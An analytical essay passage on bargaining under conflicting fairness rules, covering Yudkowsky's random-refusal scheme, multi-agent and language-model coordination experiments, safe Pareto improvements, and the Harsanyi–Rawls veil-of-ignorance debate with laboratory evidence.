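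Suppose A follows the Nash rule and considers (6, 3) fair, while B follows maximin and considers (4, 4) fair. A will take less than 6 only if B gets less than 3, and B will take less than 4 only if A gets less than 4. The best they can do is therefore just below (4, 3). A lottery with a two-thirds chance of the intermediate specification, a one-sixth chance of the strict one and a one-sixth chance of no agreement is worth exactly (4, 3), so they can get just below it by making no agreement slightly more likely.

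The penalty each imposes determines how far below (4, 3) they end up. Suppose A requires B to lose 0.05 for each unit that A falls below 6, and B requires A to lose 0.05 for each unit that B falls below 4. They then settle at about (3.94, 2.90). If B exaggerated by claiming that (3, 4.5) was fair, they would settle at about (2.92, 2.85), so B would lose about 0.05 and A about 1.

B would do slightly better by adopting A's rule, since it would then get 3. Yudkowsky argues against this because looser ideas of fairness do worse against people who might exploit them. If A knew that B would accept any rule A named, A could name the utilitarian rule and leave B with 1. His argument is therefore weaker when B knows that A holds the Nash rule sincerely and will never deal with anyone else.

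In a comment on the proposal, Stuart Armstrong suggested dropping the penalty, so that each party gets exactly what the other thinks fair for it. This gives (4, 3), which is better for both than the outcome with the penalty. But B would then get 3 whatever it claimed was fair for A, so B could hurt A, or threaten to, without losing anything itself. Another commenter therefore argued for keeping at least a tiny penalty.

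The procedure needs no common scale, because it compares each party's utilities only with that party's other utilities. But it takes the two fair outcomes as given, and B needs a common scale to work out that maximin selects (4, 4).

### Refusing at random

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, described a version for cases where a party can only accept or refuse. One player proposes a division of $10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A responder who thinks $5 is fair accepts a lower offer of q dollars with probability

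(5 / (10 − q))^1.01

The responder therefore accepts an offer of $4 about 83% of the time. The proposer, who would keep $6, expects slightly less than $5 and so gains nothing by offering less than the fair amount. The responder doesn't punish low offers more heavily because they may be honest mistakes, as Yudkowsky points out in a passage quoted in *Probabilistic Negotiation*.

If A offers (6, 3), B accepts with probability just under 2/3. A's expected payoff is just under the 4 that B considers fair for A. B's expected payoff is just under 2, slightly more than one unit below the 3 it gets at (4, 3), because the one-sixth chance of the strict specification has become an additional chance of no agreement.

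A would do slightly better to offer (4, 4), which B would certainly accept. If the responder refuses at random but the proposer simply maximises its own utility, the split follows the responder's rule. Yudkowsky therefore thinks a proposer should not simply give in to demands it considers unfair either. It could meet such a demand only some of the time, so that the responder gains nothing by making it.

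People punish low offers more harshly than his formula requires. In experiments he cites, responders accepted $5 out of $10 in 96% of cases, $4 in 79%, $3 in 45% and $1 in 20%, so a proposer who offered $3 could expect only $3.15. He suggests that the harsher punishment may make sense where some people accept almost anything. If most responders accepted $3 with probability 0.7, a proposer would expect $4.90 from them, but $3 would become a better offer than $5 if slightly more than one in 14 responders accepted it with probability 0.9.

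Both versions deliberately waste some utility. Yudkowsky devised random refusal in response to Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution on the frontier can remove every incentive to lie about one's utilities. He presented the idea informally and did not derive it from a theory of rational choice.

### Agents trained on different rules

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when neither side has such a fallback. They had in mind AI systems that companies train separately and then deploy to negotiate with each other.

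Their simplest game is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. The utilitarian rule selects Bach, while a rule that penalises inequality can select Stravinsky. In another game, the players collect coins on a grid. They get the largest total by always collecting certain coins together, but this benefits one player more. A rule that penalises inequality therefore allows the other player to take some extra coins alone.

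The researchers trained agents to maximise either the sum of payoffs or the sum minus a penalty for inequality, and to punish partners who departed from the agreed behaviour. An earlier draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, reports the average payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky when the two agents came from different training runs:

| Rules the agents followed | Player 1 | Player 2 |
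|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequality-averse | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Separately trained agents usually cooperated in games with only one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the unequal coin game, agents sometimes punished a partner with a different idea of fairness because they mistook that partner for a cheat.

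Under Armstrong's method, a utilitarian player 1 and an inequality-averse player 2 would have got (2, 1) instead of (0, 0). Stastny and colleagues prove that two such agents can do no better than this if each rule's strategies form an equilibrium. If player 1 could get more than 2 by playing the utilitarian strategy against an inequality-averse partner, it would have a reason to break an inequality-averse agreement, so that agreement would not be an equilibrium. The corresponding limit for A and B is (4, 3).

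The researchers then built agents that could switch rules. Each had a list of rules it would accept. If its partner seemed to be following a different rule, the agent picked again from its list, and it punished only what it still judged to be cheating. Coordination now failed only when the two agents' lists had no rule in common.

This flexibility also made agents exploitable. In a simpler procedure from the draft, the agents announce which rules they accept, and chance picks one that is on both lists. The payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky were:

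| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts only utilitarian | Player 2 accepts only inequality-averse | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only utilitarian | (4, 1) | (0, 0) | (4, 1) |
| Only inequality-averse | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Either | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) |

If player 1 is flexible, player 2 gets 2 by insisting on its favourite rule but only 1.5 by being flexible too. If player 2 is flexible, player 1 gets 4 by insisting and 3 by being flexible. Each therefore wants to insist while the other is flexible, but if both insist, both get nothing. A and B would face the same problem. If both accepted either the Nash rule or maximin, A would get 5 and B would get 3.5 on average, but B could gain by accepting only maximin, which would give each of them 4.

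The experiments probably understate the difficulty, because the agents knew each other's payoffs and the researchers chose the rules on their lists. Real stakeholders may hide their preferences or hold views of fairness that nobody thought to include.

### Improvements that do not require a fair outcome

In 2022, the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed another approach, the safe Pareto improvement, which changes how parties bargain so that nobody ends up worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. For example, two states about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each state the same chance of getting the territory as it had of winning the war.

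*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to parties who bargain through computer programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time for their principals. One slot is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. Failing to agree is worth 0 to both. Each assistant may insist on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield.

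Each party's program starts with the strategy that party would have used anyway. If these strategies clash, each program lists the better outcomes it would accept, and this list can depend on the other program's code. The programs then carry out an outcome on both lists, or keep to their original strategies if there is none.

The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, each party is willing to use a program that guarantees each of them at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, these minimum payoffs are (1, 1). A party can safely add outcomes that help itself and raise the other side's payoff no higher than that side's minimum, because the other side then has no new reason to bargain harder.

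This guarantee does little for A and B. Their efficient outcomes run from (0, 6) to (9, 1), so it secures only (0, 1), which means A may still get nothing. If they first agreed to consider only the frontier between (4, 4) and (6, 3), it would secure (4, 3), the same point as Armstrong's method.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, note that Yudkowsky's procedure provides a similar guarantee if everyone uses it. They add a proof that each party would choose to take part. The proof assumes that the parties commit independently, can verify each other's commitments, and don't expect a willingness to renegotiate to make the other side more aggressive. The last assumption may not hold, because parties who know that a clash will do less damage may demand more from the start.

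Parties may also disagree about what would happen without an agreement. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each may expect the other to swerve. Neither then sees tossing a coin to decide who swerves as an improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this problem by improving every outcome of a game while preserving its strategic structure. In their version of Chicken, a payoff of v becomes v/2 + 2.5. If neither player swerves, each gets −2 instead of −9. If only one swerves, that player gets 3 instead of 1, and the other still gets 5. Both should play as they would have before, so both can accept the change whatever they expect to happen.

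A and B cannot do this without side payments. Because the outcomes (6, 3) and (4, 4) are both efficient, any rescaling that makes neither party worse off must leave them fixed, and it then leaves (0, 0) fixed too. If payments could transfer utility between the parties one for one, they could share the permissive specification's total of 10. They could agree that A gets 3 plus half of what it would otherwise have got, and that B gets 2 plus half of what it would otherwise have got. Then (6, 3) would become (6, 3.5), (4, 4) would become (5, 4), and a breakdown would be worth (3, 2) instead of (0, 0). Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments also made safe improvements much more common in randomly generated games.

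### Tests with language models

Language models don't reliably coordinate when they prefer different outcomes. *FAIRGAME* (2025) had pairs of models repeatedly play a game like Bach or Stravinsky. By the end, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly, while Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, where people usually take turns. Prompting it to think about the other player helped.

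More reasoning or discussion can make parties less likely to coordinate. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), models that answered immediately nearly always settled on the first player's favourite outcome. When they reasoned first, the second player began to press for its own, and coordination declined. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that communication helped models cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma but tended to have the opposite effect when the models preferred different outcomes.

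Other models are too accommodating. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), they accepted most offers, which by Yudkowsky's standard invites exploitation. *Large Language Models and the Ultimatum Game* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) found that some models offered the other side more than half. The agreements that models reach can also be poor. In the simulated trade negotiations of *From Chats to Markets* (2026), Claude reached the frontier 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5%, and only about 8% of either model's results were both efficient and fair.

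In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can carry out one kind of safe Pareto improvement, the surrogate goal. A surrogate goal gives an agent something harmless to care about, so that threats target it instead of what the agent's owner values. For example, an agent might treat a rival's threat to burn $100 of the rival's own money exactly like a threat to spend $100 on attack advertisements. The rival keeps its bargaining power, but the agent's owner loses nothing if the rival burns the money.

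In 101 scenarios, only instructing models to behave this way worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked best. A procedure in which the model translated the harmless threat into an ordinary one, then responded to the translation without seeing the original, worked almost as well and had the fewest side effects. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and the experiments did not test whether rivals would switch to the harmless threats.

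Experiments that give agents explicit ideas of fairness come closer to the dispute between A and B. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language models bargained over road space on behalf of automated and human-driven vehicles, and making only one side fairness-minded had different effects depending on the side. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), two agents negotiated how to allocate hospital resources among eight patients. One agent was given texts on a utilitarian, Rawlsian or other ethical framework, while the other either had no assigned framework or favoured certain demographic groups. The agent given the texts partly moderated its partner's bias but did not consistently follow its framework. If A and B used agents like these, each would first have to check that its own agent was applying its rule.

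## Do probability and attitudes to risk settle the choice behind the veil?

Under most of the proposals for cooperating without a shared rule, A and B end up at or below (4, 3), although (6, 3) and (4, 4) are both feasible. They would do better if one of them could show that the other's rule rests on a mistake. Harsanyi and Rawls both start from a choice behind a veil of ignorance and seem to differ only over how a rational person chooses under uncertainty. If that is their only disagreement, decision theorists should be able to say who was right.

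### Harsanyi's counterexamples

In his 1975 critique of maximin, Harsanyi imagined someone in New York with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that starts the next day, so taking it means flying. The worst result of staying is a poor job, whereas the worst result of flying is death in a crash. A person who follows maximin must therefore stay, no matter how safe the plane is or how good the Chicago job is. Such a person could also never cross a street or get married. Harsanyi accepted that following maximin is sometimes sensible, but only when it leads to a choice whose expected utility is at or near the maximum.

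This example is a weak objection to Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) defends maximin only where the odds are unknown, the alternatives may be intolerable and gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little. The traveller knows that crashes are very rare and cares a great deal about the better job.

Harsanyi's other examples are about distribution. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. He thought this plainly wrong. The example is less convincing if we measure advantage by remaining life. Whoever goes without the drug will probably die, so the worst-off patient gets almost nothing either way. Rawls's tie-breaking rule,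 which next compares the second-worst-off positions, then favours the healthy patient.

A related example avoids this problem. A society can spend a surplus either on teaching higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and passion for it, or on training that might help a person with a severe intellectual disability learn to tie their shoelaces. Maximin requires the training, however small the benefit.

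Rawls answered in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and doesn't apply to a doctor's choice between patients. In a postscript, Harsanyi replied that his examples have nothing to do with scale, and asked how many people it takes before the principles of morality change. He noted that a country must also decide whether its medical resources should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and that this decision affects hundreds of thousands of people.

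Rawls thought that the right principle for regulating a thing depends on what kind of thing it is, so his restriction doesn't really depend on a number. But national health policy is close enough to the basic structure of society that he owed Harsanyi a fuller answer. His reply also means that B can't cite him as an authority for applying maximin to a specification for one AI system.

Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the disagreement to the continuity axiom, which rules out any outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. He thinks a follower of Rawls should reject this axiom, because losing one's basic liberties might be so bad that no gain in income justifies any risk of it. Daskal finds that rejecting the axiom could support part of Rawls's principle of equal liberties but not the difference principle. It would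 not help B in the running example, because B's utilities came from a willingness to accept a five-sixths chance of no agreement in return for a one-sixth chance of the strict specification. B therefore considers none of these outcomes too bad to risk.

### Is an equal chance a belief or a moral rule?

Harsanyi assumes that the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone. One defence of this assumption is the principle of insufficient reason, associated with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Under this principle, someone who draws a ball from one of two urns without knowing which should treat the two urns as equally likely. Rawls thought the principle too weak a basis for such an important choice.

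Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone can choose between $100 if candidate X wins the next election and $100 if X loses. Anyone who takes the first bet acts as if X had at least an even chance of winning, and anyone who takes the second acts as if X had at most an even chance. Similarly, a person who follows maximin behind the veil acts as if they were almost certain to be the worst-off member of society, and Harsanyi saw no reason for such a belief.

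But Rawls's parties don't hold this belief. He wrote that his two principles are those a person would choose if an enemy were to assign their place in society, but that the parties should not assume such an enemy exists, because they should not reason from false premises. The election bets don't prove Harsanyi's point either. Many people would rather bet $100 on a fair coin than take either election bet, a pattern that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous. No single set of probabilities explains this preference, because X's chances of winning and of losing would both have to be below one half. Harsanyi could call these people irrational, but their choice between the two election bets doesn't reveal a probability they act on.

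Harsanyi defended equal chances on moral grounds, because they give everyone's interests the same initial weight. This defence avoids Rawls's complaint that the probabilities are unsupported, but impartiality alone does not establish average utility as the right rule, which is what Harsanyi needed. A rule is impartial between A and B if swapping their utilities makes no difference, so that (9, 1) and (1, 9) are equally good. Average utility passes this test, but so do maximin and any other rule that gives one fixed weight to the better-off position and another to the worse-off, whoever occupies them. Someone who assumes equal chances for moral reasons must still decide how to weigh a good position against an equally likely bad one.

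### Giving the worse position extra weight

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) accepts Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances and his comparisons of utility but rejects his rule for choosing. In her theory, a rational person's choices depend on how much they value each result, how likely they think it is, and how willing they are to accept worse results in some cases for better results in others. A risk function r represents this willingness by turning the probability of getting at least a given benefit into a weight, which is 0 if the benefit is impossible and 1 if it is guaranteed.

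Her example is a person with a dull job, worth 4, who is thinking of joining a start-up. The new job may turn out to be worth 1, 4, 6 or 7, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.29 and 0.01. The person is sure of getting 1, has a 0.8 chance of gaining 3 more, a 0.3 chance of another 2, and a 0.01 chance of a final 1. Weighting these gains by their probabilities gives the usual expected utility:

1 + 0.8·3 + 0.3·2 + 0.01·1 = 4.01

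This is just enough to justify leaving. If r(p) = p², the weights on the uncertain gains fall to 0.64, 0.09 and 0.0001. The start-up is then worth about 3.10, so the person stays. Buchak considers both choices rational.

A follower of Harsanyi could object that this counts caution twice, since utilities inferred from gambles already include it. But on Buchak's theory, the same preferences between gambles imply different utilities. A values the permissive specification at 9 and is indifferent between a two-thirds chance of it and the intermediate specification. By the standard method, the intermediate specification is therefore worth two thirds of 9, or 6, to A. If A's risk function is p², a two-thirds chance has a weight of only 4/9, so the same indifference implies a utility of 4. The standard method includes A's caution in the utility, while Buchak accounts for it separately in the risk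 function. The calculations below treat the figures in the running example as utilities in Buchak's sense.

Let w be the weight on the better of the two positions. For a chooser with an equal chance of being A or B, w = r(1/2). If an outcome gives the better-off party h and the worse-off party l, its value is

l + w(h − l) = wh + (1 − w)l

This is average utility when w is 1/2 and maximin when w is 0.

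We can find the best outcome by starting at (4, 4) and moving along the frontier in A's favour. Between (4, 4) and (6, 3), A gains two units for each one that B loses, so moving is worthwhile if 2w > 1 − w, which means w > 1/3. Between (6, 3) and (9, 1), A gains three units for every two that B loses, so moving is worthwhile if 3w > 2(1 − w), which means w > 0.4. The strict specification is never best, because its value is 6w and the permissive specification's is always higher, at 1 + 8w.

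| w | (4, 4) | (6, 3) | (9, 1) | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 3.75 | 3 | (4, 4) |
| 0.35 | 4 | 4.05 | 3.8 | (6, 3) |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | (9, 1) |

When w is exactly 1/3, every point from (4, 4) to (6, 3) has a value of 4. The Kalai–Smorodinsky result is one of these points, but no value of w makes it the only best point.

The thresholds depend on the rates at which the parties can trade utility along this frontier, so they would differ for another frontier. They are also close enough together that risk functions of p², p^1.5 and p, which give w values of 0.25, about 0.35 and 0.5, lead to three different outcomes. Buchak's theory permits all three risk functions, so anyone defending one of the outcomes must explain why the chooser should have the attitude to risk that leads to it.

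### When the outcomes are themselves uncertain

These thresholds assume that some specification gives each party 4 for certain. But the parties may be able to reach (4, 4) only with a lottery that picks the strict specification with probability one third and the intermediate one otherwise. Behind the veil, this lottery offers a one-sixth chance of 0, a one-third chance of 3 and a one-half chance of 6. The intermediate specification alone offers equal chances of 3 and 6, which is better for any chooser who looks at final results, even one who follows maximin. To defend the lottery, B would have to judge each position by its expected utility before the draw.

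Buchak considers only outcomes that are certain once a person knows their position. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that extending her approach to uncertain prospects leads to choices that go against everyone's preferences and to choices that guarantee a worse distribution. An example of the latter uses two plans whose results depend on a coin toss, with r(p) = p² and therefore w = 0.25:

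| Plan | Heads | Value | Tails | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 2) | 2 | (6, 6) | 6 |
| Second | (1, 4) | 1.75 | (5.5, 5.5) | 5.5 |

The first plan has the better distribution whichever way the coin lands. But a chooser who knows neither how the coin landed nor their own position faces four equally likely results. The first plan is then worth 2 + 0.25·4 = 3, and the second is worth 1 + 0.5625·3 + 0.25·1.5, or about 3.06. The chooser picks the second plan, but would regret it on learning how the coin landed, even without learning who they were. This is a serious problem for using the veil to evaluate AI specifications, since their effects are rarely certain.

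### Taking risks for other people

Buchak thinks that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should adopt the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have, so each chooser can't set w by personal taste. Her example is an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and give a pulled muscle mild relief. People may reasonably choose heat for themselves, but Buchak thinks they should choose ice for the acquaintance if they don't know that person's attitude to risk. Behind the veil, her principle gives extra weight to people who are worse off than others, without giving them absolute priority.

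Buchak supports this by arguing that we owe a justification to everyone who would have done better under another choice, and a stronger one to those among them who end up worse off. In an earlier dispute over a similar question, Rawls expected the parties to avoid gambling with their descendants' prospects, and Harsanyi answered that most descendants could complain if an ancestor had sacrificed their interests to those of the worst-off person. Buchak's rule takes both complaints into account, and w determines how much each counts.

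The principle explains why people may accept more risk for themselves than inequality in society, a pattern Buchak finds in surveys about health care. But it doesn't tell A and B which specification to choose. Buchak concedes that nobody can draw a precise line between reasonable and unreasonable caution, and it would matter to A and B whether the most cautious reasonable chooser has a w of 0.3 or 0.35. It is also a moral principle about how to treat people whose attitudes we don't know, so she has not derived w from rationality alone.

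### What the chooser would have to know

Buchak's chooser must know how many people occupy each position, as well as how the worst-off fare under each arrangement, which is all that someone applying maximin needs to know. Suppose A speaks for one person and B for nine, and r(p) = p². The chance of being on B's side is then 0.9, so the strict specification is worth 0.81·6 = 4.86. This is more than the 4 from (4, 4), even though it leaves A's one person with nothing.

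Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that parties choosing principles for a whole society couldn't know how large each class would be under average utilitarianism. They would have to predict which jobs people would take and at what wages, which depends on how much each person values leisure, how much they envy others, and how well labour markets work.

Buchak replies with a hypothetical case in which we discover general laws of behaviour implying, for example, that a certain arrangement always puts 60% of people in the upper class. She sees no reason for the veil to hide this, since knowing it would not tempt anyone to favour themselves. Weithman answers that such laws would hold only under particular economic and cultural conditions. Parties who relied on them would be choosing principles for one kind of society and taking its features for granted, including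 any that are unjust. The principles could not then be used to criticise those features. Weithman also wants citizens to be able to see their principles as following from their freedom and equality alone, which Rawls connected with autonomy.

This is a good reason to hide more than impartiality requires, but only when choosing fundamental principles of justice. Weithman limits his objection to that case and allows that Buchak's approach may suit decisions such as allocating scarce medical resources. A and B face a similar decision. They know how many parties there are and what each specification is worth to them, so his objection gives them no reason to reject a weighted rule.

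### Can utilitarians avoid the question of risk?

The philosopher Hun Chung defends utilitarianism from the original position using only the principle of dominance, under which a rational person prefers an option that is never worse than another and sometimes better. His argument therefore doesn't rely on probabilities or attitudes to risk. Chung models how people respond to the economic incentives in each society and argues that, under fairly realistic conditions, everyone can expect to be better off under utilitarianism than under Rawls's two principles. Nobody would then have to lose for the sake of others, so the objection that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons would not apply.

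This result would settle the choice where it holds, but it can't hold everywhere. The difference principle selects the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group. Utilitarianism can make everyone better off than that only if it measures advantage differently or chooses from a wider set of arrangements, perhaps because Rawls's other principles exclude some of them. Chung's argument therefore depends on his economic model. It doesn't apply to the running example, where B gets 4 under maximin and only 1 under the utilitarian rule.

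### Different moral ideals

The independence axiom is decision theory's strongest support for Harsanyi. A chooser who satisfies it and the other axioms of expected utility, and who has an equal chance of being A or B, must set w at 1/2 and choose (9, 1). But Buchak denies that rationality requires it. B could also accept the axiom for personal gambles but deny that it applies when one person bears the loss and another gets the gain.

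Moehler concludes that neither Harsanyi nor Rawls wins their dispute, because they were modelling different moral ideals. Harsanyi's chooser counts every person's utility equally, without regard to who gains and who loses. Rawls, as Weithman emphasises, wanted principles that apply to people simply as free and equal moral persons. Each ideal affects what the chooser may know and how they should treat risk, so each model leads to a result that suits its ideal.

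This diagnosis seems right, and the running example supports it. A w of 0.3 could represent a belief that one will probably be the worse-off party, a cautious attitude to risk, or a moral judgement that the worse-off party's interests matter more. All three lead to (4, 4), but only the first is a belief that evidence could correct, and there is no such evidence behind the veil. Decision theorists can still expose mistakes, such as counting caution twice or judging a lottery by the wrong figures. But they can't show that w should be above 0.4 or below 1/3 without an assumption about how much one party's loss matters compared with the other's gain, which is what A and B disagree about.

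## What people choose behind an experimental veil

Decision theorists can't say how much the worse-off position should count behind a veil, but experimenters can put people in a similar situation and record what they choose. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) did this in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* to test Rawls's claims that the parties would agree unanimously on a principle and that they would choose to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. The groups agreed, but most chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, a compromise Rawls had argued against.

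### A high average with a guaranteed floor

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report the whole series of experiments, with students at universities in Maryland, Florida, Manitoba and Warsaw. Each group of five read about four principles for distributing income:

- Make the lowest income as high as possible.
- Make the average income as high as possible.
- Maximise the average, but guarantee a minimum income that the group sets.
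- Maximise the average, but limit the gap between the highest and lowest incomes to an amount that the group sets.

In the basic design, each student passed a test on these principles and applied one of them in each of four practice problems. The student then drew a slip from a bag to learn their income class, and the researchers paid them $1 for every $10,000 of income. For example, one slip for the lowest class was worth $1.30 if the student had chosen to maximise the lowest income and $0.60 if they had chosen to maximise the average.

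The group then had to choose a principle together. Discussion lasted about 25 minutes on average, and in most sessions a principle won only if all five students voted for it in a secret ballot. The researchers drew an income distribution that satisfied the principle and gave each student a random place in it. If the group failed to agree, the researchers drew from all the distributions they had prepared. The students knew that the stakes were higher than in the practice problems, but not what these distributions looked like. In some sessions each student began with a $40 credit, and the principle determined the distribution of losses.

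| Principle chosen | Groups |
|---|---|
| Highest average with a guaranteed minimum | 63 |
| Highest average | 10 |
| Highest average with a limited gap | 7 |
| Highest minimum | 1 |

Another seven groups, all in Warsaw, failed to agree. The organisers there mistakenly ended the session at the first impasse instead of letting the students keep talking.

One of the practice problems shows how much the winning principle leaves undecided. Incomes are in thousands of dollars a year. The averages are not in the original and assume that all five classes are the same size.

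| Income class | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 32 | 28 | 31 | 21 |
| Medium high | 27 | 22 | 24 | 20 |
| Medium | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Medium low | 13 | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Low | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Average | 21.6 | 20 | 21.2 | 18.2 |

Maximising the average selects the first distribution, and maximising the lowest income selects the fourth. Maximising the average with a floor on the lowest income selects the first if the floor is $12,000, the third if it is $14,000 and the fourth if it is $15,000. The result also depends on the floor in the running example. Two groups can therefore choose this same principle but want very different distributions because they set different floors.

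The groups set floors ranging from $2,000 to $24,000 a year, though more than half fell between $10,000 and $14,000. Average floors at the North American universities ranged from about $10,300 to $11,300, while the average in Warsaw was about $19,700. The students' attitudes to redistribution explained 44% of the variation in floors, and attitudes and location together explained 57%.

The result is also weaker evidence against Harsanyi than it looks, because he proposed maximising average utility, not average income. For example, if utility is the logarithm of income, so that an extra dollar matters less to richer people, the third distribution in the table has the highest average utility. The payments were too small for the value of an extra dollar to fall much, but the students may have thought of them as the annual incomes they represented.

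In the transcripts, students said that nobody should starve and that a high income floor would discourage people from working. Yet in most sessions a random draw determined everyone's income, so a high floor could not have made anyone work less. The students seem to have been relying on beliefs about real economies, and students with other beliefs might have chosen differently.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested whether details of the design had produced the result. Removing every mention of justice from the instructions raised the average floor only from $12,125 to $12,413, but the comparison involved four groups with each version, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The similarity between countries is better evidence. Under the basic design, nine of the 12 Polish groups that reached agreement chose a floor, as did all 14 North American groups, although Poland was then under communist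 rule.

### When saving more people also helps the worst-off

Other experiments seem to favour utilitarianism. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants. Some participants first considered what they would want in a dilemma if they didn't know which of the people affected they would be. They then responded to the ordinary version of the dilemma, and made more utilitarian choices than participants who had not done this exercise. The effect appeared in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a real donation and a policy decision about self-driving cars.

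In the donation experiment (Marketplace, 2020), participants could give $200 to an American charity, which could cure one American of blindness, or to an Indian charity, which could cure two Indians. In the veil exercise, they were told that they had a one-in-three chance of being the American and a two-in-three chance of being one of the Indians. The medical dilemma, described by the careers website Ladders, involves a hospital that is short of oxygen. There the chances were one in ten of being the patient who would lose the oxygen and nine in ten of being one of the patients it could save.

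Harsanyi's rule and Rawls's rule favour the same choices in these dilemmas. Behind the veil, taking the oxygen from the one patient raises the chooser's chance of survival from 10% to 90%, so anyone who wants to live should prefer it, however cautious they are. Maximin on its own gives a tie, because somebody dies either way, but Rawls's tie-breaking rule also favours saving nine people. The same reasoning applies to curing two people instead of one, if all three are equally badly off without the cure. Participants who resisted the utilitarian choice probably had other reasons, such as objecting to harming one patient to save others or wanting to help their compatriots.

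A follow-up showed that the veil can counteract self-interest. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people during the COVID-19 pandemic who should get a scarce ventilator, in two online studies with 414 and 1,276 participants. Considering the question without knowing whether they were younger or older made participants more willing to save younger patients, especially older participants, who otherwise opposed favouring the young. But here too both rules can support the same choice, since a young patient who dies loses more years of life and has also had the shorter life.

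Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right. The findings may help a consequentialist argue against someone who thinks certain harms are always wrong. They don't help A argue against B, because both judge specifications by their results and disagree about how to distribute the benefits.

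### A principle for an AI assistant

For *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues recruited 2,508 people online for five studies. Each participant joined a group of four in a tree-harvesting game, and a random draw assigned them to one of four fields, some much richer than others. Participants had to choose whether an AI assistant would maximize the group's total harvest, which meant helping players in the richer fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some chose before learning which field they had, and the others already knew.

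Participants expected a bonus that grew with their own harvest, but the researchers paid everyone the maximum of £1.50. The other three players were bots, and only participants in the fourth study knew this.

| Study | Design | Participants | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written description of the game | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2 | The same, with a larger sample | 890 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Real-time game | 891 | 2.2 |
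| 4 | Participants know the others are bots | 253 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 235 | No significant effect |

The odds ratio is the odds that participants behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged, divided by the same odds for participants who knew their field. If half of the informed participants had chosen this principle, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% did so behind the veil. The figure of 9.3 is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6.

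Weidinger and colleagues report that most participants behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged, whereas only one of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's 81 groups chose to maximise the lowest income. The options offered can explain much of this difference. Suppose someone likes (6, 3) best in the running example because it combines a high total with a reasonable minimum. If the only options are (9, 1) and (4, 4), this person must give up one of those aims, and may well choose (4, 4). Weidinger and colleagues offered no principle with a guaranteed floor in their AI experiments, but they suggest testing one.

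The wording may matter as well. In the fifth study, participants saw the same charts of the results but no description that mentioned disadvantaged players, and the veil no longer had a significant effect on their choice. The study was too small to show that the effect had disappeared, but the result weakens the claim that people were responding only to the distribution of trees.

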